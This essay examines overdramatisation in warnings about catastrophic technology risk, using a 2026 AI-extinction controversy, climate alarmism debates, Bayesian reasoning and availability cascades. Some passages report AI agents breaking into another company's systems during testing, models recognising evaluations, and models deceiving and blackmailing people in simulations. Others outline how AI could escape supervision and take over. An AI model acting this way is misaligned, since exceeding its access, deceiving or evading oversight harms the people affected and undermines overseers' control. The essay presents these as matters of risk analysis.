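# Overdramatisation in debates about catastrophic technology risk and its effect on credibility

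## Warnings about disasters that have never happened

Debates about catastrophic technology risk concern disasters that would kill vast numbers of people and that, in their worst forms, have never happened, such as an all-out nuclear war or an AI system escaping human control. People who warn of such disasters are often accused of overdramatisation, which means presenting a danger in a way that makes it seem more likely, worse, nearer or more certain than the speaker's evidence supports. People who dismiss the warnings also use strong language, and they risk the opposite error of making a danger look smaller than it is. Experiments and the historical record can both help show how much either error damages a speaker's credibility, which is an audience's readiness to believe a claim because of who makes it.

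### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. He had worked for about three years, first at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", as CBS News reported in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Superintelligence means an AI more capable than the most capable humans, and a self-improving one would do the research that produces its own successors. Coxon's most widely shared claim was that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". He also said, in a passage that IBTimes Australia printed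 in *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, that many executives and senior researchers use sober language with the press but admit in private that they are afraid.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (how to make AI systems act as people intend), replied the next day that Coxon was correct. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," he wrote of the chance that AI kills all humans. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Financial Express noted in *'AI could kill all humans'* that the figure was Hubinger's own, not a company estimate, and that he later called the risk from existing models low. Coxon said on CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction. Stanciuc (2026) explained in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon considered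 the safety work at both companies inadequate given the competitive pressure around it, but did not call it a sham.

The two statements are easy to confuse. Coxon's is about what a group of people believe, with a horizon of about 2030. It contains no number, and "could" fits one chance in a thousand as well as one in two. Hubinger's gives his own belief, with a horizon of 2036 and a number that is only a lower bound.

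Colleagues could vouch for Coxon's sentence with some authority, since they know what people in their offices think. Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, reported that Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, vouched for it and found senior staff generally more worried than junior ones. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's centre for AI standards, wrote that recent progress had led him to see a meaningful risk. These statements are good evidence that the fear is sincere and common inside the companies, but weaker evidence that it is correct, because colleagues share much of the same information and may share the same mistakes.

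Coxon's post had over 115 million views on 9 September, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, and 150 million a day later, according to Constantin, citing Bloomberg. These figures count each time the post appeared on a screen, so fewer people than that will have read it. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that by 11 September dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action. Their proposals ranged from a compulsory "kill switch" in AI systems to a ban on superintelligence. When a reporter asked President Trump whether he had any concerns about extinction, he said he had none and that his worry was losing the AI race to China.

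Within days people were arguing about the speakers as much as about the claim. David Sacks, an investor and Trump's former AI adviser, suggested that someone had "orchestrated" the resignation (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Sacks co-hosts the podcast "All-In", and *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) described an episode in which the hosts spent much of their time portraying the uproar as a "doomer" campaign. Three days later, in a phone call to the podcast's conference, Trump called the fears of AI catastrophe a "hoax". The suspicion of a campaign gained some support when the news site Pirate Wires reported that a communications firm with clients in AI safety had helped to arrange Coxon's media appearances, although Coxon had told a Fox News host that he had not worked with any third parties. Asianet Newsable relayed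 the story in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* and noted that Pirate Wires did not challenge Coxon's claims about the risk itself.

Coxon left Anthropic two months before his shares there would have vested, and he told Mills that he therefore had nothing to gain from talking up the company's value. He did keep shares in OpenAI, and at Stanford in November a political scientist, Robert Reich, asked him whether that stake undermined his credibility. Coxon answered "I like money, bro", which NDTV used as a title, *I Like Money, Bro*. A few days later he promised to give the value of the shares to AI safety organisations, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026).

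Others judged the prediction by its tone. One senior House Democrat, who spoke to Solender anonymously, thought Coxon was wrong and said that people who make "extreme predictions like that" usually undermine their own credibility. The technology newsletter Big Technology complained that only two opinions were getting attention: that AI has a good chance of killing everyone, and that the warnings are marketing for AI companies. Very little of this helps establish whether the 10% figure is accurate.

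### Why a disaster without precedent is hard to judge

An insurer can price a car policy because cars crash every day. It divides the number of crashes among drivers of a certain age by the number of such drivers to get a probability that anyone can check against next year's claims. Human extinction has never happened, so there are no cases to count, and nobody would be left to check an estimate if it did happen.

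The absence of past disasters is reassuring, but less than it seems. A hazard with a 1% chance of striking each year would still leave ten quiet years in a row about 90% of the time (0.99^10 ≈ 0.904), so a quiet decade hardly distinguishes it from a negligible hazard. The record is even weaker evidence about AI, because Coxon and Hubinger both locate the danger in systems that nobody has built yet. Whether or not they are right, we should expect to have seen no extinction and no near miss on that scale so far, so the record is consistent with their claim but doesn't support it.

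Warnings of an AI catastrophe rest on an argument and partial evidence. The argument is roughly that companies are trying to build AI that can do AI research, and if they succeed, the systems may improve faster than people can supervise them. Nobody yet knows how to make sure that a system much more capable than its makers keeps to human aims. A system with other aims might treat people as an obstacle, and with enough access to money, machines and networks, it might be able to remove them. Each step depends on the one before, and a reader may find the first likely and the last far-fetched.

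The partial evidence is mostly about the early steps. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, while pursuing a goal in the test. Coxon cited such incidents as "warning shots" and told Mills that models now recognise when researchers are testing them. In other experiments, which Financial Express summarised, models deceived and blackmailed people in simulated settings. These results make it more credible that an AI system will pursue a goal by means its makers never approved. They do not show how far a much more capable system would take such behaviour or whether people could stop it.

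People who accept all of these facts still disagree widely. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable" on British television. Sanger and Volz noted in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers* that many computer scientists think the warnings are overinflated.

Listeners who cannot settle an argument on its merits have to rely on other cues. The most immediate is tone, which the anonymous Democrat used. Two others are motive and past record. On past record, an essayist in the British magazine Prospect recalled that some founders of AI research in the 1950s expected machines with human-like thought within a couple of decades, but no computer beat the world chess champion until 1997. The essayist also asked whose expertise should count, and objected that interviewers treat people in the industry as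 the natural authorities on its dangers while ignoring or sidelining outside critics.

It is reasonable to use such cues, and most people judge doctors and car mechanics in much the same way, but the cues are often ambiguous. If public alarm leads to pauses and stricter laws, it lowers the value of AI companies, and Coxon, who owns OpenAI shares, speaks against his own interest when he raises the alarm. But if alarm makes the product look powerful and therefore desirable, the same shares give him a reason to exaggerate. Reich's question at Stanford was whether Coxon lived by his own principles, and someone can fail that test and still be right about AI. The optimistic forecasts of the 1950s are ambiguous too. Other people made them about other machines, and they concerned how soon machines would think, so they count more against a confident date than against the danger.

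### Probability, base rates and Bayes' rule

Big Technology called the risk "completely unquantifiable" and described percentages like Hubinger's as guesswork that looks mathematical. The objection is sound if a probability has to be a counted frequency, but the word has a second standard meaning, a degree of belief. In this sense, someone who gives an event a 10% chance is as confident of it as of drawing the only black ball from a bag of ten. Such a number can be badly founded, and it can suggest more precision than the speaker has. It is still more informative than "could", because listeners can work out which bets the speaker should accept, and two people can compare their numbers to see how much they disagree.

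Degrees of belief can be criticised, for example by checking a forecaster's calibration. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 10% of the things they call 10% likely should happen. Calibration can only be measured over many forecasts, so it can't test a single forecast of a one-off event. Ten years of survival would not refute Hubinger's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction, because that estimate implies that survival is 90% likely. A forecaster can build up a record on questions that resolve sooner, but skill at those may not carry over to a question about human extinction.

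Another check is the base rate, the frequency of an event in a group of similar cases before anyone looks at the particulars of the case in hand. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, then gives the amount by which new evidence should shift that starting point. Its simplest form uses odds, the chance that something is true set against the chance that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

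The prior odds are the odds that a claim is true before considering the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after considering it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a region has 1,000 old dams and that dams of this type have a 2% base rate of failure within ten years. The prior odds that any one dam will fail are then 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. An inspector warns about a particular dam. Inspectors have given such warnings for 80% of the dams that later failed and 10% of the dams that held, so the likelihood ratio is 8. Multiplying the prior odds by 8 gives posterior odds of 8 to 49, which is a probability of 8 in 57, or about 14%. Counting dams gives the same answer. Inspectors would warn about 16 of the 20 dams that would fail and 98 of the 980 that would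 hold, so about 14% of the 114 dams they warned about would fail.

An inspector who says the dam *will* fail has overstated the case, because the chance of failure is still only about one in seven. But that is seven times the risk estimated before the warning, and the families below the dam would be foolish to ignore it just because most such warnings come to nothing.

For AI extinction, both inputs are in dispute. People disagree about which similar cases should supply the base rate. One person may count earlier inventions, none of which killed everyone, while another may count species that met a more capable competitor, many of which fared badly. This choice can lead them to very different conclusions even if both reason correctly from the same evidence. With a likelihood ratio of 8, as in the dam example, someone who starts at odds of 1 to 999 ends at a probability of about 0.8%, and someone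 who starts at 1 to 9 ends at about 47%.

The likelihood ratio is no easier to estimate. To weigh the break-in at Hugging Face, a reader has to ask how much more probable such an incident is in a world where AI is heading for catastrophe than in one where engineers will learn to control it. A reader who thinks such incidents are about equally likely in both worlds will put the ratio near 1, so the break-in will barely change their odds of catastrophe. The same question applies to the cues. People have reason to accept help from a communications firm whether their warning is true or mistaken, so the firm's involvement shifts the odds of extinction very little. If Coxon's denial that he had worked with third parties was false, it gives listeners a better reason to doubt his reports of private conversations, for which they have only his word.

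Much of this vocabulary is common in the rationalist community, a loose network of people around various blogs, meet-ups and the web forum LessWrong, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Its members try to reason with explicit probabilities and correct for known biases, and they helped develop many of the arguments for AI extinction risk. They care about how people frame claims because vivid language can shift a belief further than the evidence warrants, and because they want outsiders to take their warnings seriously.

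## What overdramatisation is and what it is not

A dam inspector who says a flood will happen when the chance is one in seven overstates its probability. He could also get the probability right and still mislead the families below the dam, by describing water up to their roofs when his survey points to water at their doorsteps, or by warning them about this winter when his figure covers ten years. A listener needs different evidence to detect each of these errors.

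### The five parts of a warning

A warning about a disaster has up to five parts:

- Probability is how likely the disaster is, over some period and under some conditions.
- Severity is how much harm it would do if it happened.
- Nearness is how soon it would happen.
- Confidence is how firmly the speaker claims to know these things. Two engineers may both put the chance of failure at 14%, one from the records of a thousand similar dams and the other from a glance at the wall.
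- Vividness is how strongly the words or pictures make an audience imagine the harm.

Evidence can show that a speaker has overstated the probability, severity or nearness of a disaster, or has claimed to know more than anyone knows. It can't show that a picture is too vivid, because a picture alone is not a forecast. Joubert (2020), in *War of Words*, opened an article on the language of climate change with a photograph of a young kangaroo that had burned to death against a fence in an Australian wildfire. The photograph accurately records one death, but nobody could tell from it how often such fires will occur.

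Vividness can still leave an impression stronger than the literal claim. If a council prints the correct chance of a flood, one in seven, under a full-page painting of a flooded street, some readers will come away expecting the flood, partly because detail tends to make an event seem more likely.

A definition of overdramatisation has to cover what the audience comes to believe as well as what the speaker literally claims. A speaker overdramatises a danger if the audience ends up thinking it is more probable, severe, near or certain than the speaker's own evidence supports. Some researchers think climate scientists are more prone to understate dangers than to overdramatise them.

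On this definition, a warning can be overdramatised and still come true. If the inspector says the dam will burst when his evidence supports only a one-in-seven chance, he has overdramatised, and he is right by luck if it does burst. A warning of a one-in-seven chance would not have been exaggerated, even if the dam stood for another century.

The definition also makes overdramatisation depend on who is listening. When Joubert interviewed the Australian climatologist James Risbey, he asked, "What is 'rapid'? Relative to what?" Joubert pointed out that a century is fast to an oceanographer but not to a politician who thinks in five-year terms. The same sentence could inform oceanographers at a conference and mislead newspaper readers. No speaker can prevent every misreading, so a fair test is what an ordinary member of the intended audience would conclude.

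### Strategy and sincere error

Some speakers overdramatise on purpose, presenting a danger as greater than they believe it to be, while others sincerely believe the danger is greater than the evidence suggests. The definition covers both because they leave the audience with the same false impression. Deliberate exaggeration gives listeners a reason to distrust whatever else the speaker reports, whereas sincere exaggeration is a reason to doubt the speaker's judgement on that subject but not their honesty.

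Proving that an exaggeration was deliberate requires evidence of what the speaker privately believed, which is hard to get. The economist Julian Simon wrote in 1996, in a passage that DeSmog reproduces, that some environmental forecasts were "knowingly exaggerated or false", but his example rested on a misquotation. Jacob Coxon's claim about the private fears of AI executives is a charge of deliberate understatement, and it is just as hard to check.

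A speaker's tone can be both sincere and useful to the speaker, so its usefulness alone doesn't show that it is strategic. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes two camps among people who worry about AI: moderates, who favour cautious language, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours stark language. In its account, members of both camps say what they honestly believe, and also happen to think that their own way of talking is better public relations.

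### Bluntness, fear, hype and lies

Bluntness is stating a conclusion without softening it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, defended it in an interview with Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*. He said that people have a long history of not wanting to sound alarmist and that someone "has to say what's actually happening". This is a good defence if the speaker is right about what is happening. A mechanic who says "your brakes have failed" is blunt and may be accurate. The risk is that a speaker who drops polite phrases such as "I'm afraid that" will also drop words such as "probably", which changes the claim.

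A fear appeal is a message meant to change what people believe or do by frightening them. Photographs of diseased lungs on cigarette packets are fear appeals, and they can accompany an exact account of how often smoking kills. A fear appeal becomes overdramatisation when it leaves people more afraid than the facts warrant.

Hype exaggerates the power or importance of a technology, often to sell it, and need not involve a warning about danger. For example, a company is hyping its product if it promises an AI cure for cancer within two years with nothing to support the date. Hype and overdramatisation overlap when a speaker exaggerates what a machine can do to show how dangerous it is.

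Lying requires asserting something one believes to be false. People can overdramatise without lying, because true statements can mislead by what they leave out. "Engineers have found that the dam could fail" is true of the dam in the example, but a speaker who says only that omits the six-in-seven chance that it will hold.

A writer can also describe the worst case without overdramatising. Engineers, for example, map the land that would flood if the dam of a full reservoir burst. Such a map shows the maximum severity, and a reader who knows its purpose won't mistake it for a forecast. Other readers could make that mistake if someone reprints the map without its caption.

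### Alarming or alarmist?

The longest argument over when a strong warning becomes an exaggerated one has been about climate change. Nerlich (2013), in *Moderation impossible*, searched major newspapers and found the word "alarmist" applied to climate change as early as 1980. The word first appeared in a headline in 1989, when the climatologist James Hansen answered a critic with an article called "I'm not being an alarmist about the greenhouse effect".

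Ereaut and Segnit (2006), in *Warm Words*, a report for a British think tank, tried to describe the language of alarmism. They reviewed about 600 press articles, as well as advertisements, news clips and websites, and sorted the language into "repertoires", or habitual ways of talking. They recognised the alarmist repertoire by its extreme vocabulary, urgent tone, echoes of disaster films and talk of acceleration and irreversibility. This was a sensible way to study persuasion, which was their purpose. But it fails as a test for exaggeration because it does not compare the language with the evidence, so a scientist who accurately reported an irreversible change would be using the alarmist repertoire.

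In November of that year Mike Hulme, a climate scientist at Britain's Tyndall Centre, criticised the new language in an article on the BBC's website. In the article, which Lawson quotes at length in *The dangers of crying wolf over the climate*, Hulme wrote that the phenomenon of "catastrophic" climate change had been "constructed", and that campaigners, politicians and scientists were ignoring the careful hedging around scientific predictions. He later made the charge more precise, as a complaint about overconfidence that evidence can settle. According to The Ecologist's *'Hollywoodisation' of climate science doesn't work*, he said scientists were presenting tentative predictions in words such as "disaster" and "apocalypse".

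In *The new climate discourse*, Risbey (2008) checked six descriptions that Hulme had objected to: "catastrophic", "rapid", "urgent", "irreversible", "chaotic" and "worse than previously thought". For each, he took the ordinary meaning, summarised the research it might describe, and judged whether the two were consistent, inconsistent or ambiguous.

For "rapid" he proposed a comparison of two timescales. If τ_cc is the time over which the climate changes and τ_res is the time that people or ecosystems need to respond, the change is rapid when

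τ_res ≥ τ_cc

Farmers can switch crops fairly quickly, so gradual warming may not be rapid for them. But a city may need decades to rebuild its water supply, so a fall in rainfall within ten years is rapid for it.

Risbey applied a similar test to "urgent". A decision is urgent when the time left before a harm becomes unavoidable is close to the time needed to prevent it. Floods from the melting of the Greenland ice sheet could be centuries away, but Risbey argued that the relevant deadline is the moment when the melting can no longer be stopped. Oceans delay the warming from past emissions by decades, and power stations and transport systems take decades to replace. He concluded that perhaps only one or two decades remained to cut emissions.

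Risbey's verdict on "catastrophic" depended on how fast the sea rose. Losing the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets would raise it by about seven and five metres respectively. He thought this would be a catastrophe by any reasonable definition if it took a few centuries, but over thousands of years people could adapt and the word would become ambiguous. "Worse than previously thought" had mixed support, since estimates of the warming from doubled carbon dioxide had barely changed in a century, but emissions and sea level were rising faster than expected. "Chaotic" had the weakest support, and he called it somewhat exaggerated given the uncertainty about sea level, though still defensible. On balance he found the six terms consistent with the science, so he called the new language alarming rather than alarmist.

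RealClimate (2007), a blog by climate scientists, had applied much the same standard to a book by Mark Lynas about progressively hotter worlds. Its reviewer admitted that the chapters on five and six degrees of warming start to sound alarmist, then asked what research on such temperatures they were based on.

Risbey's method is better than judging by style, but it has limits, some of which he acknowledged. He called the exercise subjective and told readers at the outset that he took the "alarming" side. The terms came from a single critic, so they are not a sample of how people talk about the climate. Several of the verdicts also rest on the same ice-sheet research, so they would all weaken if that research proved wrong.

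A deeper problem is that a vague word, like the "could" in Coxon's post, is easily consistent with the evidence. Risbey conceded something like this to Joubert in 2020, when he said of such terms, "They are strong terms, but they are vague", and that scientists must therefore work harder to supply context. His study compared words with findings and did not measure what readers took the words to mean. It is good evidence that the words were permissible descriptions, but it does not show whether they gave the public an accurate impression.

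He did point out that scientists often object to "catastrophic" because it carries a hidden value judgement, but few object when a colleague calls an impact "mild". The same standard should apply to both words, and so to critics as much as to advocates.

### Schneider's double ethical bind

Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford University, described the pressure to overdramatise in a 1989 interview with the magazine *Discover*. He said that scientists are bound to tell the whole truth, including every doubt and caveat, but are also human beings who want to reduce the risk of a disaster. For that they need public support, which requires media coverage. He said scientists therefore "have to offer up scary scenarios", make simplified and dramatic statements, and say little about their doubts. He called this a "double ethical bind" that no formula can solve. Each scientist, he said,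 must find the right balance between being effective and being honest, and he hoped that this meant being both.

Critics have often quoted the passage without that last sentence, in which Schneider hopes that scientists will give up no honesty for influence. When the quotation ends at "balance", he seems to be telling them to decide how much honesty to give up. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, in *Climate change prediction*, print both versions to show how sceptics used the shortened one as evidence that climate scientists exaggerate.

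Simon went further in March 1996, when his version in the American Physical Society's newsletter included the words "Scientists should consider stretching the truth", which Schneider had never said. Simon told the editor of the error after the issue had gone to print. Schneider replied in print that he had been expressing disdain for a soundbite culture that forces the choice on scientists, and that he had campaigned against the idea that the end justifies the means. According to Times Higher Education's *No grey areas in a green's world*, he also claimed that the part about scary scenarios was a tongue-in-cheek caricature of dealing with the media. He gave that explanation after the controversy, and "we have to" is still an unfortunate phrase. But the last sentence of his original quotation was already there in 1989, so he did not invent it to defend himself.

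In his reply, Schneider suggested that scientists look for metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty. He also suggested that they write at several lengths, from editorials to books, so that anyone who hears the short version can look up the caveats. He asked them to keep three questions separate: "what can happen" and "what are the odds", which are scientific, and what to do, which is a choice about values. Separating the first two helps explain how a scary scenario misleads, since listeners easily take a description of what can happen as a claim that it is likely.

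The bind is partly real, since nobody can fit every caveat into thirty seconds of television, but a short statement can still be true. "There is about a one in seven chance that this dam will fail within ten years" takes about five seconds to say and includes both the probability and the period. A speaker who has time for "this dam could kill hundreds of people" has time for that. The short statement omits the reasons for believing the number, which makes it less convincing but not less honest.

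Competition is the harder part of the bind. If a producer prefers the guest who says "will", the guest who says "one in seven" may never be heard, however accurate they are. Scientists also face pressure from colleagues not to be dramatic. Schneider told a seminar in 2001, as Stanford University reported, that twenty years earlier most people would have considered "scientific advocate" a contradiction in terms, and that tolerance had since grown only up to a point. A scientist may therefore lose an audience by being careful and lose colleagues' respect by being dramatic. A speaker can resist these incentives, though not without some loss. They don't make honesty and effectiveness incompatible, and how far the two conflict depends on how audiences respond to dramatic messages.

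### Four hard cases

Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction is calmly worded and contains no imagery, so someone judging by tone would not call it overdramatised. Whether it is overdramatised depends on the evidence. If the evidence supported only 0.1%, the estimate would be too high by a factor of at least a hundred, a far larger error than most lurid adjectives introduce. If the evidence does support the estimate, it is alarming and accurate.

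Climate scenarios raise a different difficulty. A scenario is a conditional statement: if emissions follow a certain path, the planet will warm by a certain amount. The path need not be likely. Joubert's article gives 2.9°C to 3.4°C of warming by 2100 if countries made the efforts outlined at the UN talks of 2019, then states that the actual growth of emissions "puts us way above that", at 4°C or more. This presents a conditional result as the expected future. The warming figure may be sound, but the article also implies a high probability that nobody argued for.

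Brysse and colleagues came close to the same step in 2013. They noted that emissions had tracked the high-end scenarios in the decade before the financial crisis, and concluded that the scientists' worst case "has in fact been realized", although they mentioned the objection that such projections were never meant to be reliable over short periods. The objection is strong. Risbey reported that emissions had grown by less than 1% a year in the 1990s and by more than 2.5% a year in the early 2000s. Over 80 years, 1% annual growth would multiply emissions by about 2.2, and 2.5% growth by about 7.2, so one decade's trend is a poor guide to emissions in 2100. A writer who wants to present the high-end scenario honestly only has to keep it conditional and say how likely the path is, or admit that nobody knows.

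The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), where "it" means superintelligence, is a harder case to classify because they mean it literally. They write "We do not mean that as hyperbole", and Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* quotes that line before demanding extraordinary evidence. It is fair to judge each part of their claim exactly as they wrote it.

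The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* implies that the probability of disaster is close to 100% if somebody builds a superhuman AI. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, calls this thesis unproven and lists three questions that the book doesn't settle: how hard it is to align an AI, whether a misaligned one would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. If, to use invented figures, each question had an 80% chance of going the pessimists' way and the three were independent, the chance of disaster would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. A defender could reply that the questions are not independent, because a sufficiently capable machine might make all the answers bad at once. This would raise the figure, but only a very strong argument would bring it near 100%. Even AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone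 Dies"* (2025) describes the loss of control as the "default outcome", which leaves room for exceptions.

The predicted harm is the most severe possible, the death of every person. UnHerd's *What the tech giants aren't telling us* (2025) reports the argument that an AI with strange goals would have no particular use for a planet with oxygen and mild temperatures. This is a reason to expect terrible harm from an AI that has already won, but it supports the prediction that everyone dies somewhat less firmly, because it is also consistent with some people surviving.

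The title does not exaggerate how soon a catastrophe could happen, because it gives no date. Readers who assume it means the next few years have added that themselves, perhaps influenced by the surrounding publicity.

The title's weakest point is its confidence. It has no "probably", though people who know the arguments well disagree with it. UnHerd finds the book's case compelling but calls Yudkowsky and Soares outliers, and mentions the blogger Scott Alexander as someone who takes the danger seriously but thinks it much less probable. This disagreement gives an outsider reason to think the question less settled than the title implies, though it doesn't prove Yudkowsky and Soares wrong.

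The title uses six plain words and no imagery, whereas the publisher's description calls artificial superintelligence a "global suicide bomb". Anyone who finds the title overdramatised should therefore object to its certainty. That objection holds unless the book's argument settles the three questions on Lawfare's list. If the certainty is an error, it looks like a sincere one.

The last hard case is a story about a fictional AI called Sable, which takes up one of the same book's three parts. *AI 2027*, a narrative published the same year, is similarly detailed but includes dated predictions that people can score. An author who labels such a story as one possibility makes only a modest literal claim, since almost any exact sequence of events is improbable. The story can still answer a reader who doubts that there is any route from a computer program to a catastrophe, because one plausible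 route is enough, but it cannot show how likely the catastrophe is. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique of the book, argues that parables and fiction take up the space where readers would expect evidence. The label protects an author from the charge of making a false forecast, but if readers finish the story believing that events will probably go that way, and nothing else in the book justifies the belief, the author has still overdramatised the danger.

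## How advocates and critics each use strong terms

A story like the one about Sable gives readers one future to picture out of the many its writers consider possible. People who warn about AI often tell such stories, sometimes only a sentence long, and they also borrow images from religion and war. Their opponents use strong terms too, and some describe the losses from caution as vividly as anyone describes those from carelessness.

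### Demons, weapons and geniuses

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, asks readers to imagine that a "country of geniuses" appears somewhere in the world in about 2027. Its 50 million inhabitants are all far more capable than any Nobel prize winner and think ten times as fast as anyone else. He then lists what a national security adviser should worry about, from hostile intentions to mass unemployment. The analogy makes an abstract topic concrete, and Amodei admits that it is imperfect. He also says that such AI could be "considerably further out", but readers are more likely to remember the country and its date than this qualification.

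Some warnings about AI use religious imagery. Elon Musk said in 2014 that with artificial intelligence "we are summoning the demon", and in March 2023 Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin wrote in the New York Times that "we have summoned an alien intelligence". Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of technology coverage, collected these and similar lines that spring in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*. Calling AI a demon implies that it has a will and means harm. Advocates and critics disagree about whether AI systems will have harmful aims, so a listener who accepts the image accepts much of the conclusion before hearing any argument.

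Harris also told an audience that AI is to everything else what "nukes are to the physical world". Nuclear weapons have destroyed two cities, and the comparison implies that AI's destructive power is equally proven, which it isn't. Eliezer Yudkowsky's best-known line from the same month, in *Time*, was "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He meant it literally, as a way for governments to enforce an international ban on training the largest models. Someone who finds this excessive has to argue that the danger is too small to justify the policy or that the policy would fail, not just that the sentence is violent.

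Warnings about AI are also often vague about time. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tweeted that we are "potentially not that far away from potentially scary" AI tools, which no future date could prove wrong. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that powerful AI "could be as little as 1–2 years away", and said he was repeating what he had written in 2024. The earliest date had moved by more than a year while the phrase stayed the same. People who hear it every year may come to feel that the danger is always about to arrive, or that it never will. In the same essay Amodei also made a firmer claim, that there is a "very strong chance" of such AI within the next few years, which will look weaker if those years pass without it. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who is more worried about AI than Amodei is, put the chance of such AI by the end of 2027 at less than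 10%. He feared that people would remember Amodei's "could" as a failed prediction.

### How an availability cascade works

A strong claim about a risk can take over public debate even if few people have examined it. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed an explanation that starts from the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely an event is by how easily examples come to mind. Deer caused about 500,000 car collisions in the United States in 1996, which killed 100 people, but the news covered industrial waste dumps far more. Kuran and Sunstein thought this coverage was why Americans saw the dumps as the greater danger to themselves.

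A cascade usually begins with a striking event. Kuran and Sunstein's main example was Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, beside an old chemical dump that became national news in 1978. Few residents of such a place can test the water themselves, so they rely on each other's opinions. In Kuran and Sunstein's illustration, Ames says that a dump is dangerous. Barr has doubts but drops them because Ames seems convinced. Cotton would have laughed at the idea, but starts to take it seriously because two people he knows believe it. Douglas sees three alarmed people and accepts the claim without further thought, and Entin decides that so many friends can't all be wrong. In an informational cascade like this one, everyone treats other people's beliefs as evidence, which is often sensible.

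Entin mistakenly counts his friends as four separate pieces of evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that he starts at odds of 1 to 9 that the dump is dangerous, and that the alarm of one person who has looked into it has a likelihood ratio of 3. If all four friends had looked into it independently, the combined ratio would be 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81, and Entin should end at odds of 81 to 9, or 90%. If three of them merely followed Ames, they would sound the same, but the combined ratio would still be 3, and he should end at 3 to 9, or 25%.

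People also adjust what they say to protect their reputations. An official who privately thinks a chemical spill is harmless may give worried speeches about it so that nobody calls him callous. Sceptics have to justify themselves at length, while people who join the alarm don't, so some sceptics keep quiet. Kuran and Sunstein call this a reputational cascade.

In an availability cascade, the two processes feed each other. Each public statement, sincere or not, makes the danger easier to recall and so persuades more people, who then make statements of their own. Doubts also become harder to find, so a resident who at first thinks the press is overreacting meets fewer neighbours who agree with her and eventually wonders whether she has missed something obvious. The town can end up with a nearly unanimous opinion that is based on very little information and that a small shock can reverse.

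This mechanism can spread true beliefs as well as false ones. Kuran and Sunstein listed the struggle for black civil rights among their examples of cascades, and they thought people who dramatise a neglected danger sometimes perform a public service. If a town treats anyone who mentions a real danger as a fanatic, people who agree will keep quiet until somebody makes it safe to speak. The same process can hide a serious risk. If AI executives are more afraid than they admit, as Jacob Coxon claimed, the social pressure on them has been to sound calm.

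Critics of AI warnings have embraced the theory. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, in *Availability Cascades*, calls it the most important idea he has encountered in twenty years. He introduces it with H. L. Mencken's remark that politicians keep the public alarmed with "an endless series of hobgoblins, most of them imaginary". Kuran and Sunstein did not show that most are imaginary. Their three detailed cases were Love Canal, the apple spray Alar, and the crash of TWA Flight 800. They chose these as examples of costly overreaction, and three cases chosen that way can't be used to estimate what share of public alarms are false.

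Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) also objected to the theory in *Fear of Democracy*, a reply to Sunstein. They argued that people who disagree about a risk are partly arguing about which way of life the law should endorse, and that expert cost-benefit analysis leaves this out. In their view, a citizen who resists the experts' figures may be defending a value rather than misjudging a probability.

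### Who gains from alarm, and who gains from calm

Kuran and Sunstein call people who try to start cascades "availability entrepreneurs". They think many, perhaps most, of these people believe their own claims, because they are subject to the same heuristic and their friends keep reminding them of the danger. But the entrepreneurs also respond to incentives. Newspapers and television stations want larger audiences, so they prefer stories about danger to stories about safety, and their reporters rely heavily on material that interest groups supply. When journalism students at the University of Tennessee sent out a press release from a group they had made up, many newspapers printed it without checking, and one added details of its own.

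Money can influence a message without anyone lying. American news outlets run stories about suicide at Christmas, though the rate isn't unusually high then. According to Kuran and Sunstein, some of the information comes from suicide hotlines, which raise much of their money near the end of the tax year. They stressed that the hotlines' operators have honourable aims, and that the donations may save more lives than are lost because of the publicity.

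Weiss-Blatt makes a harsher version of this argument about AI, which she calls "Panic-as-a-Business". She notes that Musk's foundation provided 3.5 million of the roughly 4 million euros in the 2021 budget of the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. This shows how a donor who is already worried can decide which organisations exist, even if the institute's staff exaggerated nothing. Recruitment works similarly, because a research group that wants talented people to leave other careers has to convince them that its problem is more urgent than the ones they already work on.

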